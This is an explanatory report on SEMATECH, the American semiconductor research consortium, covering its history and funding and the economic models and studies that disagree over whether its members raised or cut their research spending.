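# SEMATECH and the evidence on whether research consortia raise or cut their members' research spending

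## SEMATECH's members, money and change of purpose, 1987 to 2015

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was a research consortium of American makers of semiconductors, or chips. Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, ran it from a plant in Austin, Texas. The US Department of Defense paid about half its costs for most of its first decade. SEMATECH worked on the machines, materials and steps that factories use to turn discs of silicon into working circuits. It did not design chips for the market or sell any.

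Economists studied SEMATECH to learn whether pooling research raises or cuts companies' research spending. Competitors that pool some of their research may spend less, because they stop paying separately for the same work, or more, because they agree to fund work that none of them would have paid for alone. SEMATECH was large, public and well documented, and became the standard case for studying this question. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, concluded that members cut their research spending, but Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems with that result. The same question now arises for developers of artificial intelligence, some of whom fund or carry out safety research together.

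To make much sense of either study, readers need to know what SEMATECH's members had to pay, what they got in return, and how much both changed in its first five years.

### Why chip makers and the Defense Department founded it

In 1975 American companies held nearly 60% of the world's open market in chips, and Japanese companies held 20%. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that by 1986 the American share had fallen to a little under 45% and the Japanese share had risen to a little over 45%. The losses were worst in dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip of computers, where the American share fell from near 100% to less than 5%. These figures cover only "merchant" producers, which sell chips to others, and leave out "captive" producers such as IBM, which made chips for their own machines. With captive production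 included, the United States was still ahead in 1986, by 50% to 39%, but merchant firms supplied most of the military's chips.

American merchant chipmakers lost an estimated $2 billion in the slump of 1985 and 1986, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the first annual report of the federal council that advised on SEMATECH. Their American suppliers also lost ground, as the US share of the world market for chip-making equipment fell from 70% in 1982 to 59% in 1987.

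Investment was part of the explanation. A firm's research spending is what it spends on research and development in a year, including any dues it pays to a consortium, and its research intensity is that spending as a percentage of its sales. Mayer reports that from 1982 to 1986 research intensity was about 12% for American merchant firms and 14% for Japanese firms, though the two countries spent similar amounts in dollars. American firms spent about 15% of sales on factories and machinery, while Japanese firms spent more than 30%. The Defense Science Board gave a somewhat larger gap in research intensity (10% against 13%). It added that most of what American firms counted as research was the design of products for immediate sale, while Japanese firms spent on technology with a long-term payoff.

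The chip industry was one of the most research-intensive in the country. In 1989 American merchant chip makers spent 12.3% of their sales on research, against 3.1% for American industry as a whole, according to figures cited by Irwin and Klenow. At that rate, a firm with sales of $500 million would spend around $60 million. Cutting that to $55 million would lower its research intensity, the share of sales spent on research, by one percentage point, from 12% to 11%. Because dues count as research spending, a firm that pays $5 million to a consortium and takes $5 million out of its own laboratories has not changed its research spending. Intensity also falls when sales rise and research spending stays the same. Chip sales rose and fell sharply, which makes it hard to infer a firm's motives from changes in its intensity.

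The Defense Science Board argued that the American military needed a commercially successful domestic chip industry. American forces relied on better weapons to offset larger enemy numbers, and those weapons depended on electronics and therefore on chips. A country could stay ahead in chips only by making them in high volume, and only commercial customers bought enough to support that. The Defense Department bought less than a tenth of the world's chips by value and about 3% by number, far too little to keep an industry alive. If American chipmakers lost the commercial market, the military would depend on foreign suppliers for its most advanced parts.

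The Board's main recommendation was a manufacturing institute owned by a consortium of American firms. Industry would put up about $250 million to start it, and the Defense Department would add about $200 million a year for five years. The Board took some of its reasoning from Japan, where companies often avoided duplicate work by developing basic technology together, then competed fiercely over products. So the Board hoped both to end duplicated research and to increase the long-term research that American firms neglected. Economists would later try to tell these two effects apart.

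*The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Reagan administration opposed a consortium of government and industry. Congress nonetheless authorised the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million a year, half of what the Board had asked for. The Board had also wanted its institute to sell limited numbers of advanced chips to prove that it could manufacture at low cost, but SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips.

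American competition law had long discouraged joint research between rivals. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave a partial exemption from antitrust law to research consortia that registered with the government. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*, legislators had in mind Japan's VLSI projects of the late 1970s in particular, in which Japanese chip makers had done research together. The museum credits the Act with making SEMATECH possible. SEMATECH's by-laws kept it well within the exemption by forbidding it to take up any matter concerning how individual members developed, marketed or priced their chips.

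### What members paid and what they received

SEMATECH incorporated as a non-profit company in August 1987 with 13 charter members. By 1988 it had 14: Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they accounted for about three quarters of the American semiconductor industry's revenue. Each had a vote on the board. Only American-owned firms could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away at least one Japanese company with American operations (Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi, and Flamm and Wang name NEC).

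Each member paid dues of 1% of its previous year's semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum raised the rate for firms with chip sales below $100 million, so a company that sold $50 million of chips would have paid 2%. The maximum lowered the rate for firms with sales above $1.5 billion, and one that sold $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. For a firm that paid the 1% rate and spent a share of its sales on research that was typical for the industry, dues came to about a twelfth of its research spending.

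The government's share was a matching subsidy, paid in proportion to what members contributed. It came through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. By law, federal, state and local governments together could not contribute more than half of SEMATECH's research costs in a year. The budget of about $200 million a year was therefore half dues and half public money. A firm that paid $10 million gained access to $200 million of research, though some of it might be of little use to the firm. In exchange for its money, the Defense Department could use SEMATECH's technology as if it were a member. The state of Texas, its university and the city of Austin offered a further $68 million in money and services over the life of the programme to get the plant built there.

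Members also lent engineers, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin. They stayed for between 6 and 30 months, then took what they had learned back to their companies. For a small company, lending engineers could be a heavier burden than paying the dues.

A member could leave SEMATECH after giving two years' notice. SEMATECH did not restrict the research members did in their own laboratories. The dues fixed what each firm paid for joint work but not its total research spending, which is why economists could disagree about SEMATECH's effect on that total. A firm could add the dues to its existing research budget, pay them out of that budget, or cut its own research spending by more than the dues because joint work had made some of its projects unnecessary. Irwin and Klenow point out that some compulsory payment was essential, because if contributions had been voluntary,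 each firm would have done best to pay nothing and benefit from the work the others funded.

Spillovers created the same temptation when firms decided whether to join. A spillover is the part of one firm's research that benefits other firms without payment. Economists write its size as β, which runs from 0, where a rival gains nothing from the firm's work, to 1, where the rival gains as much as the firm that paid. If β is 0.3, research that costs the firm $10 million is worth as much to the rival as $3 million of the rival's own research. β tends to be high for research on manufacturing equipment, because the results are usually built into a machine that its maker wants to sell to everybody.

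SEMATECH's original rules were meant to reserve these benefits for members for a limited time. An equipment maker that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year. Only members could license SEMATECH's own inventions for the first two years, after which other American firms could license them for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers disliked losing a year of sales to non-members, who objected just as strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the one-year restriction in late 1991. Members kept a right to buy new equipment first, which in effect gave them a lead of six to nine months. SEMATECH also ended the exclusive licences.

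### From a model factory to contracts with equipment makers

SEMATECH originally planned to operate like a world-class chip maker, but without selling chips. It would design, build and run production lines in Austin, develop complete manufacturing processes on them, and transfer those processes to its members. Its targets were set by the width of the circuit lines on a chip: 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. Narrower lines fit more circuits on the same piece of silicon. According to estimates that Mayer reported at the start of 1989, success by 1993 would have put members six to twelve months ahead of the best foreign producers and about three years ahead of where most American merchant firms would have been on their own.

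A different idea, also present from the beginning, was that SEMATECH should pay equipment and materials companies to develop better products and use its own plant mainly to test them. This became its main activity during 1989. According to *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer 1990), the best account of the change, the decision to shift money came in December 1988 and the reorganisation that carried it out came in June 1989. SEMATECH planned to spend 20% of its budget on outside projects in 1988, 30% in 1989 and 53% ($137 million of $260 million) in 1990.

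Actual spending took longer to change. Disputes with suppliers over who would own the resulting inventions delayed the early contracts, and SEMATECH had signed only three by the end of June 1989. It signed five more in the following quarter and nine in the last quarter of the year. Mayer, citing SEMATECH's annual report, puts outside research in 1989 at $38 million, which includes work by universities and national laboratories. Irwin and Klenow put contracts with equipment makers alone at less than $30 million. By their figures, equipment makers received about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget in 1991, or 56%. SEMATECH's purchases of equipment for experiments in its own plant fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

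SEMATECH moved in this direction for several reasons. The suppliers were in worse shape than expected. The American share of the world equipment market had fallen from 66% in 1984 to 49.5% in 1988, and SEMATECH's own members reportedly planned to buy more than 60% of their processing equipment for the next two generations of chips from Japan. The members had reason to worry about relying on Japan, because they said some Japanese suppliers were delivering their newest machines to American customers at least two years late. No single chip maker could afford to rescue the American suppliers, so the task suited a consortium.

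Money was also a constraint. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel and SEMATECH's chief executive, told Mayer that SEMATECH could have afforded a fully integrated production line only if it had made chips to sell, which its charter did not allow. Such a line also needed a real product to run on it, and members would have had to supply that product's designs and processes, which were among their most valuable secrets. Mayer doubted that they would have done so. By contrast, competitors that buy the same machine lose little by discussing its faults with each other.

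A contract with GCA, a Massachusetts maker of wafer steppers, is an example of the new method. Steppers project circuit patterns onto silicon and are among the most critical machines in a chip factory. SEMATECH agreed to buy 15 to 20 of them for between $24 million and $32 million and place them with at least five members. The members would run the steppers on their own production lines, compare them with foreign machines, improve them and share what they learned. GCA would get revenue, technical advice and a chance to win back customers, almost all of whom it had lost. SEMATECH eventually invested $75 million, but GCA closed. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this as perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

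Mayer was ambivalent about the change. A large part of the case for public money had been that it would lengthen the horizon of private research, but improving machines already on the market shortened it. He noted that another consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, had also drifted towards short projects, and he suspected that any consortium under market pressure would do the same. But the reason for letting industry lead was that it could respond to the market faster than a government agency, and by that standard SEMATECH had done what its founders intended.

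The change also affected who benefited. Members could keep a manufacturing process handed over in Austin to themselves, at least for a time, but equipment makers could sell an improved stepper to non-members once SEMATECH had dropped its rule against such sales. Irwin and Klenow accept that this shift and the looser exclusivity rules probably increased spillovers to non-members. William Spencer, who succeeded Noyce, used this to defend the public subsidy, arguing that the whole industry gained from it if every American chip maker could buy the equipment.

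Under Spencer, SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan in 1992, known as SEMATECH II. It aimed to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology, use computer simulation to design processes and equipment, and make a factory's tools and software work together as one system. By 1993 the board had also asked for work on chip design, testing, materials and packaging, most of which the original plan had left out. A study that treats SEMATECH's first six years as a single programme therefore averages over at least two rather different ones.

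### Departures and objections

The reorganisation of 1989 exposed a conflict between large and small members. The largest already had advanced manufacturing processes and wanted SEMATECH to secure a domestic supply of good machines. Smaller members had hoped it would provide them with such processes. In his report of May 1990, Mayer observed that some small members might have begun to ask whether the dues were still worth paying. Members had first been able to give notice of withdrawal in December 1989.

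LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed in January 1993, leaving 11 members. All three gave the same reason: SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was now giving grants to equipment companies. The budget figures support this complaint, and Mayer had described it two years earlier, before any member had left. Departing firms did have a motive to blame the consortium, though, and Micron at least had another source of process technology, which it had licensed from IBM. In early 1994 the press reported that AT&T, one of the largest members, had also given notice of its option to leave.

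Some companies never joined. Executives of smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said that they could not afford the dues and that it would be even harder to send their best engineers to Austin for a year or more. Even as members, they would have had little influence on the research programme. The complaint about dues had some force, because the minimum payment made them proportionally highest for the smallest firms. Irwin and Klenow report a 1994 criticism by the economist Cohen, who argued that a subsidised consortium covering only part of an industry harms the firms outside it, because they must compete against government-backed rivals.

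These changes in membership complicate the evidence on research spending, because comparing members with non-members partly means comparing two kinds of company. The firms that joined SEMATECH were mostly large, and the firms that left were those that found its research least useful.

### The end of the subsidy and after

By 1992 American chip makers had again overtaken the Japanese in world market share. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) gave its members' employees most of the credit for this but took credit for the equipment makers' recovery. *Federal Research*, a 1992 review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, said it was unclear how much credit SEMATECH deserved for the turnaround. A 1986 trade agreement had also stopped Japanese firms from selling memory chips below cost in the United States, and no one has found a good way to separate its effect from SEMATECH's.

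Recovery weakened the case for public money. Congress had at first committed funds for only five years. The Defense Department proposed in 1992 to stop setting money aside for SEMATECH, but Congress renewed the subsidy in 1993. In July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to do without it. Some accounts date the end of federal funding to 1996 and others to 1997. According to the final report, the last appropriation, of $50 million, came late in fiscal 1996, so fiscal 1997 was the first year without one. DARPA's *SEMATECH*, a short historical note, also describes the consortium as self-supporting by 1997. The CSIS analysis refers to a lack of government support after 1993, but the final accounts contradict this. By the time federal funding ended, the government had contributed $848 million and the members $863 million.

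While SEMATECH received public money, it never objected when non-members profited from better equipment. After the subsidy ended, it depended on dues alone and, as its final report explains, had to offer members an advantage over firms that did not pay. Its mission statement of February 1996 promised members "shared competitive advantage", whereas earlier versions had referred to American leadership. The members continued to pay their dues.

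SEMATECH next dropped its restriction to American firms. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers. In 1998 it set up a separate organisation, International SEMATECH, for the growing number of projects with foreign chip makers, and a year later the original consortium merged into it. Flamm and Wang counted 13 members in the early 2000s, eight American and five foreign. SEMATECH later moved from Austin to Albany, New York, where the state university's nanotechnology college absorbed it in 2015.

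Congress drew on SEMATECH's example in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research consortium with a wider remit and a much larger budget. The CSIS analysis urged the new centre to copy SEMATECH's industry leadership, its freedom to change course and its use of engineers on loan, and warned that the plan for the centre to support itself within five years was unrealistic. In August 2025, before those five years were up, the Commerce Department moved to take back about $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit company that the previous administration had chosen to run the centre.

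## What economic models say about cooperation and research spending

While SEMATECH was starting up, economists were modeling whether firms that cooperate on research spend more on it or less. Most of these models have two stages. Firms first decide how much research to do to lower their production costs, then decide how much to produce and compete for customers. A firm's research helps it compete in the second stage, but spillovers may help its rivals too.

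### Research cartels

The best-known model is in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms make the same product. Its price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, a is the price at which customers would stop buying, and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Without research, each unit costs A to make. If the first firm does x₁ of research and the second does x₂, the first firm's unit cost falls to A − x₁ − βx₂, where β is the size of the spillover.

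In this model, x is the amount by which a firm's research lowers its own unit cost. The firm must spend γx²/2 to achieve this, where γ sets how expensive research is. Because x is squared, a firm that wants twice the cost reduction must spend four times as much.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin first let each firm choose its own research, taking the other's as given. They then let the two firms form a research cartel, in which they set their research budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit. The members of the cartel keep separate laboratories and results, so β does not change, and they still compete for customers. The amount of research each firm does is:

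Competing firms: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Research cartel: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The cartel does more research than the competing firms only if β is above one half, because of how one firm's research affects the other firm's sales. Suppose the first firm lowers its own unit cost by $1. It can then sell more at a lower price, which reduces the second firm's sales by 1/(3b) units. But the spillover also lowers the second firm's unit cost by β dollars, which raises its sales by 2β/(3b) units. The net effect on the second firm's sales is (2β − 1)/(3b), which is negative when β is below one half and positive when it is above.

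A competing firm ignores how its research affects the other firm's profits, but a cartel takes this into account. The cartel therefore does less research than competing firms would when spillovers are low, because the research mainly takes customers from the other member, and more when spillovers are high, because the research helps the other member.

In an example with a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, two firms that form a research cartel each cut their research from 26.3 to 15.9 when the spillover rate β is 0.2, and raise it from 17.5 to 31.3 when β is 0.8. These figures measure research by the reduction in unit cost it achieves. Spending changes by a larger proportion because each further reduction is more expensive than the last. It falls by nearly two thirds at β = 0.2 and more than triples at β = 0.8.

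The cartel is more profitable for its members in both cases, but it benefits their customers only in the high-spillover case. Total output falls from 87.7 to 79.4 at β = 0.2, which means higher prices, and rises from 87.7 to 104.2 at β = 0.8. In the low-spillover case, the firms raise their profits by agreeing to compete less in research and cutting their spending on it, without making research any more efficient.

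D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also calculated how much research would be best for firms and customers together. At β = 0.2 this is 46.9 per firm, well above what the firms do with or without the cartel, and the cartel widens the gap. The original article had an inequality the wrong way round, which made full collusion, over output as well as research, look closest to the best amount when spillovers were low. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this in an erratum under the same title. With low spillovers, firms that compete in both stages come closest.

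According to the erratum, β tends to be higher for general research done well before a product exists than for the development of a specific product. It is also higher among members of a cooperative agreement, who learn more from each other than firms outside one do. By that reasoning, β was probably high for much of SEMATECH's work.

### Joint ventures and joint budgets

In a research cartel, firms set their research budgets jointly but share no more of their results than before. In a research joint venture, firms share their results, whether or not they also set budgets jointly. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that a joint venture whose members set their own budgets leads to less technological progress and higher prices than independent research does. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a joint venture with joint budgets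 gives the largest combined gain to firms and customers of any arrangement in the paper.

Flamm and Wang state the ranking in terms of effective research, the research a firm benefits from regardless of who paid for it. Whatever the spillovers were beforehand, a joint venture with separate budgets produces the smallest amount of effective research and one with joint budgets produces the largest. Firms with separate budgets free ride because each receives everything the other discovers. Research therefore gives neither firm a lead over its competitor, and each would rather let the other pay.

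*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) sets out a two-firm version of this model for teaching. In its example, the price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 25 to make before research. A firm's unit cost falls by the square root of its effective research. The paper's formulas give the following results for spillovers (β) of 0.2 and 0.8. The figures for joint ventures are the same in both cases because sharing results raises β to 1.

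| Arrangement | Spending per firm, β = 0.2 | Effective research per firm, β = 0.2 | Spending per firm, β = 0.8 | Effective research per firm, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets and results | 11.7 | 14.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Research cartel | 4.4 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Joint venture, separate budgets | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Joint venture, joint budgets | 9.2 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

A joint venture can cut its members' research spending while raising their effective research, so lower spending does not always mean less research. Two firms that start with spillovers of 0.2 and form a joint venture with joint budgets cut their spending from 11.7 to 9.2 each, while their effective research rises from 14.1 to 18.4. If they start with spillovers of 0.8, the same joint venture triples their spending. In this example, the joint venture raises spending only if spillovers (β) start above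 about 0.31.

This ranking does not hold for the numbers from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. With β at 0.2, their research cartel lowers each firm's unit cost by 19.0, but a joint venture with separate budgets would lower it by 28.6, so that kind of joint venture is not the worst arrangement. The results differ because spillovers work differently in the two models. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's, a firm receives a share of its rival's results. In the model of Kamien and colleagues, it is as if the firm received a share of its rival's spending and added it to its own, with diminishing returns applying to the total.

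Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, compared the two models and concluded that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's is of doubtful validity when spillovers are large. *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* gives a simple test of such models, which is that a given research budget should lower costs more if one laboratory spends all of it than if two independent laboratories split it. Suppose the budget is 100, β is 0.8 and γ is 2. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, one laboratory lowers unit cost by 10, but two laboratories that spend 50 each lower it by 12.7 for both firms, so the model fails the test. In Goeree and Hinloopen's version of the other model, the two laboratories lower it by only 9.5, so that version passes.

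The 1988 model explains well why a cartel might raise or cut research spending, but it is a poor guide to what SEMATECH's members could save by sharing research. The model assumes that two laboratories always discover different things and can add up their results. They therefore never duplicate each other's work, and a consortium has no duplication to remove.

Neither model describes SEMATECH closely. Its members funded some research jointly, but they did the rest in-house, tried to keep it secret, and used it to compete with one another. Most models of this kind also assume that every firm in the industry joins and that the government pays nothing. Flamm and Wang point out that neither was true of SEMATECH. The ranking is also disputed, since Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, questioned whether a single venture with joint budgets is the best arrangement for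 an industry.

### How much in-house research the dues could replace

Irwin and Klenow needed a prediction that they could compare with SEMATECH members' accounts, so they used a simpler framework. They wrote a member's effective research as:

Effective research = own research + (1 + λ)θ × total dues

Total dues are the sum of all members' payments. The government matches them at rate λ, so λ = 1 means a dollar of public money for each dollar of dues. The usefulness parameter, θ, is the number of dollars of a member's own research that one dollar of consortium research replaces. If θ is 0.1, $10 million of consortium research in Austin is worth as much to a member as $1 million of research in its own laboratory.

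Suppose SEMATECH has 14 members of equal size, each of which pays 1% of its sales in dues, and the government matches the dues in full. The dues total 14% of one member's sales, and the match brings the consortium's budget to 28%. Its research is therefore worth 28θ% of sales to each member.

A member's response to this windfall depends on why it does research. Its dues don't vary with how much research it does in-house, so joining the consortium doesn't change the marginal cost of in-house research. If consortium research is a perfect substitute for in-house research, the marginal benefit is also unchanged as long as total effective research stays the same. The member therefore keeps its effective research constant and cuts in-house research by 28θ percentage points of sales. Its dues add one point, so its total research spending falls by 28θ − 1 points.

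A firm with $500 million in sales and $60 million in research spending would pay $5 million in dues. Fourteen such firms would pay $70 million, and the government match would double that to $140 million. If each consortium dollar replaces 10 cents of the firm's own research (θ = 0.1), the firm can cut its laboratory spending by $14 million, to $46 million. With dues, it then spends $51 million on research. Its research intensity falls by 1.8 points, from 12% to 10.2% of sales, but it has access to as much useful research as before.

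Irwin and Klenow used the same arithmetic to set an upper limit on θ. Members had spent about 10% of their sales on research before SEMATECH. If 28θ reached 10, which happens at a θ of about 0.36, they would have no reason to do any research of their own. They still did most of their research in-house, so θ must have been well below 0.36. A θ of only 0.086 is enough to cut spending by 1.4 percentage points, roughly what Irwin and Klenow went on to estimate. At that level, a dollar of consortium research replaces less than nine cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14.

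Part of the predicted fall comes from the subsidy. If the government had paid nothing, in-house research would have fallen by 14θ points instead of 28θ, and total research spending in the example above would have fallen by 0.4 points instead of 1.8. Members' spending can therefore fall both because they stop duplicating work and because public money replaces private money, and their accounts do not separate the two.

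Assuming equal members also obscures how the effect on spending varies with company size. With SEMATECH's actual budget of about $200 million and a θ of 0.1 for every member, each could cut $20 million of its own research. A company with $500 million in sales pays $5 million in dues and spends $15 million less overall, which is 3% of its sales. A company with $3 billion in sales pays the maximum of $15 million and spends $5 million less overall, which is under 0.2% of its sales. The same θ would therefore have an obvious effect on the first company's accounts but an almost invisible one on the second's. Irwin and Klenow allow θ to differ between firms. They suggest that it may have been higher for large members, which had more say over what SEMATECH did, and low for those that left.

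### The sharing and commitment hypotheses

The calculation above expresses the sharing hypothesis, that a consortium lets members spend less by not duplicating each other's research. Under the rival commitment hypothesis, members spend more because the consortium binds them to fund research with high spillovers. If the commitment hypothesis is right, SEMATECH's dues paid for work that no member would have funded alone, and members had no reason to cut their own research. Their total research spending would then rise by the amount of the dues, which was 1% of sales, or at most about $100 million a year across all members.

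The hypotheses also differ in what they predict for profit and productivity, as the table shows.

| | Sharing hypothesis | Commitment hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Members' research spending | Falls by 28θ − 1 points of sales | Rises by up to 1 point of sales |
| Members' profit | Rises immediately by the amount saved | Falls at first, then rises after a year or more |
| Members' productivity growth | Does not change | Rises after a delay |

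Under the sharing hypothesis, members learn what they would have learned anyway, but for less money. Their profit rises as soon as they cut spending, but their factories do not improve any faster. Under the commitment hypothesis, members pay for research first and learn something new later. They should then pull ahead of non-members, unless non-members benefit just as much.

Each hypothesis has to explain why some firms joined and others did not. The commitment hypothesis depends on the subsidy and on members' early access to new equipment, because firms would otherwise have stayed outside and let others pay. The sharing hypothesis has to explain why firms stayed out, because if membership saved money for all firms equally, nearly every chip maker large enough to avoid the minimum dues should have wanted to join. Irwin and Klenow conclude that SEMATECH's research must have been much more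 useful to some firms than to others.

Irwin and Klenow recognise that both hypotheses can be true, since SEMATECH may have ended duplicated work on some projects and started new work on others. By their accounting, the change in research spending could then be anywhere from the full fall under the sharing hypothesis to a rise of one point. They took a fall in spending as support for the sharing hypothesis and regarded the fall as efficient.

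### Other reasons for spending to fall or rise

Flamm and Wang accept that pure sharing can cut spending in the way Irwin and Klenow describe, but they dispute that an observed fall in spending is enough to show that sharing caused it.

One objection to Irwin and Klenow comes from the cartel models. They treat a joint commitment to fund research as something that raises spending, but in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a cartel raises spending only if spillovers are high. When the spillover parameter β is 0.2, two firms that share no results cut their research by 40% if they set budgets together. A fall in research spending could therefore come from a joint commitment that is bad for customers.

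This objection identifies a gap in the logic, but it is less convincing as an account of what SEMATECH did. A research cartel lowers spending by limiting the research members do in their own laboratories, and SEMATECH set no such limits. It controlled only its own budget, which was small compared with what its members spent on their own research. Members could have informally agreed to limit that spending, but neither pair of economists offers evidence that they did.

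The assumption that consortium research substitutes for in-house research is easier to challenge. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their analysis becomes more complicated without it. Consortium research can also complement in-house research by making it more worthwhile. Flamm and Wang illustrate this with two companies that must each complete three preliminary projects before starting a final project of their own. They use letters to represent the costs, but numbers make the argument easier to follow.

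Suppose companies A and B both need the results of three preliminary projects, which cost $90 million in total. Company A's final project costs another $30 million and would bring in $100 million. Company B's costs another $40 million and would bring in $110 million. Working alone, A would have to spend $120 million and B $130 million, so both would lose money and neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $45 million for it, which lowers A's total spending to $75 million and B's to $85 million. Both projects are now profitable, so both companies go ahead, and their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million.

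If each final project would instead bring in $200 million, both companies would have gone ahead on their own, at a combined cost of $250 million. When they share the preliminary work, they still spend $160 million in total, but that is now $90 million less than they would have spent separately. The sharing arrangement is the same in both cases and neither involves spillovers, so whether spending rises or falls depends on which projects were already worth doing.

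Both situations probably existed among SEMATECH's members. They were established companies with large research programmes, so much of the preliminary work in Austin would have replaced research they were already doing. But each also had projects it had rejected as too expensive, and cheaper preliminary work would have made some of those profitable. Flamm and Wang have no data on which effect was larger. They say only that their account is as plausible as the assumption of perfect substitutes, and that no evidence supports that assumption.

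Other models give some support to the idea that joint research complements firms' own research. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do both at once, as SEMATECH's members did, and the two reinforce each other because what firms learn from their partners also helps the work they do alone. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D With Spillovers* separates research on manufacturing processes from research on products, and finds that greater spillovers in one can lead firms to do more of the other. This fits SEMATECH fairly well, since it worked on manufacturing and left chip design to its members, who might have designed more chips once they could make them better. These are theoretical results about what could happen under certain conditions.

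If consortium research complements members' own research strongly enough, Irwin and Klenow's upper limit of one point also no longer holds. A member could increase its in-house research on top of paying its dues, which would raise its total spending by more than the dues.

### New firms and industry-wide spending

Irwin and Klenow's calculation ends with the members' spending cuts. Flamm and Wang also ask what happens to the savings. For simplicity, they ignore the subsidy and assume that a dollar of consortium research replaces a dollar of in-house research at every member. With 14 members, each dollar spent in the consortium then lets members cut a combined $14 from in-house research, so the industry as a whole spends $13 less.

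Members still sell the same chips at the same price, so they keep the savings as extra profit. Higher profits attract new firms, which have to do their own research. The industry's research spending recovers part of the $13, and its total effective research could end up higher than before the consortium.

In the model behind this argument, new firms enter until no firm earns more than its costs, so the industry's margin over production costs exactly covers its research spending. Research as a share of sales then equals 1 divided by the product of the number of firms and the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1 and ten firms, the industry spends 10% of its sales on research. With twelve firms, competition narrows the margin and the share falls to 8.3%. Entry therefore offsets some of the initial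 fall in research spending, but research as a share of sales still settles below its original level.

The entry argument matters more for a consortium's long-run effect than for its first few years. A company that wanted to manufacture chips had to build a factory first, and SEMATECH's members would have kept their savings in the meantime. Companies that designed chips and paid others to make them could enter faster, but they had less use for research on manufacturing. Flamm and Wang also concede that their model does not fit differences in research spending between real industries particularly well.

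### Whether savings justify a subsidy

Irwin and Klenow conclude that a public subsidy can make sense under their commitment hypothesis, because firms would otherwise spend too little on research that benefits others. It does not make sense under their sharing hypothesis, because firms that save money by pooling their research have every reason to do so without help.

Flamm and Wang reply, citing a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that research can deserve a subsidy even if it has no spillovers. Suppose a piece of research costs $100 million and its results are worth $150 million to the people who would use them. The firm doing the research has a perfect patent, so nobody can copy the results, but it has to charge all users the same price and cannot collect the full value from those who would have paid more. If the most it can earn is $80 million, it will not do the research,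 although society would gain $50 million from it. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would make the research profitable.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas lead to the same conclusion. With the numbers used earlier and β set to zero, competing firms do 28.6 units of research each, while the best amount for firms and customers together is 33.3. Competing firms can also do too much research, as Flamm and Wang acknowledge. Companies racing each other to a patent may together spend more on research than the patent is worth.

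The two sides are partly answering different questions. Irwin and Klenow are right that firms that save money by sharing do not need to be paid to form a consortium. SEMATECH's members kept paying dues after federal funding ended, which is consistent with this. But firms can be willing to form a consortium and still do less research than would be best for the country, and Arrow's argument applies to that shortfall. SEMATECH was a good use of public money only if the extra research was worth more than the subsidy cost, and a change in members' spending cannot show whether it was.

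The subsidy may also have drawn in firms for which the research was not worth its full cost. In Irwin and Klenow's accounting, a member of an unsubsidised consortium of 14 equal firms recovers its dues only if θ is above 1/14, or about 0.07. If the government fully matches members' dues, this threshold falls to 1/28.

### What a change in spending can show

Flamm and Wang expect sharing alone to lower members' research intensity. If the data showed a rise, they would conclude that something else, such as a joint commitment to high-spillover research or a complement effect, had more than cancelled the savings from sharing. They would take a fall to mean only that any such effects were too small to cancel the savings. Even if members spent less in total, SEMATECH could have paid for a good deal of research that nobody would have done otherwise.

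A rise in members' total research spending is also hard to interpret. If SEMATECH's research had been worthless (θ = 0), members would have had no reason to cut their own research, and their total spending would have risen by the full one point of dues. The commitment hypothesis predicts the same rise for a consortium that works perfectly. Members of a worthless consortium would eventually leave, but they had to give two years' notice, and the two cases would look the same in the spending figures during that time.

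When members' research spending falls, their effective research can stay the same, fall or rise. It stays the same if members stop duplicating each other's work or use public money in place of their own. It falls if they agree to compete less in research or rely on partners to pay for work that everybody shares. In the joint venture that starts with low spillovers and sets budgets jointly, effective research rises even though spending falls.

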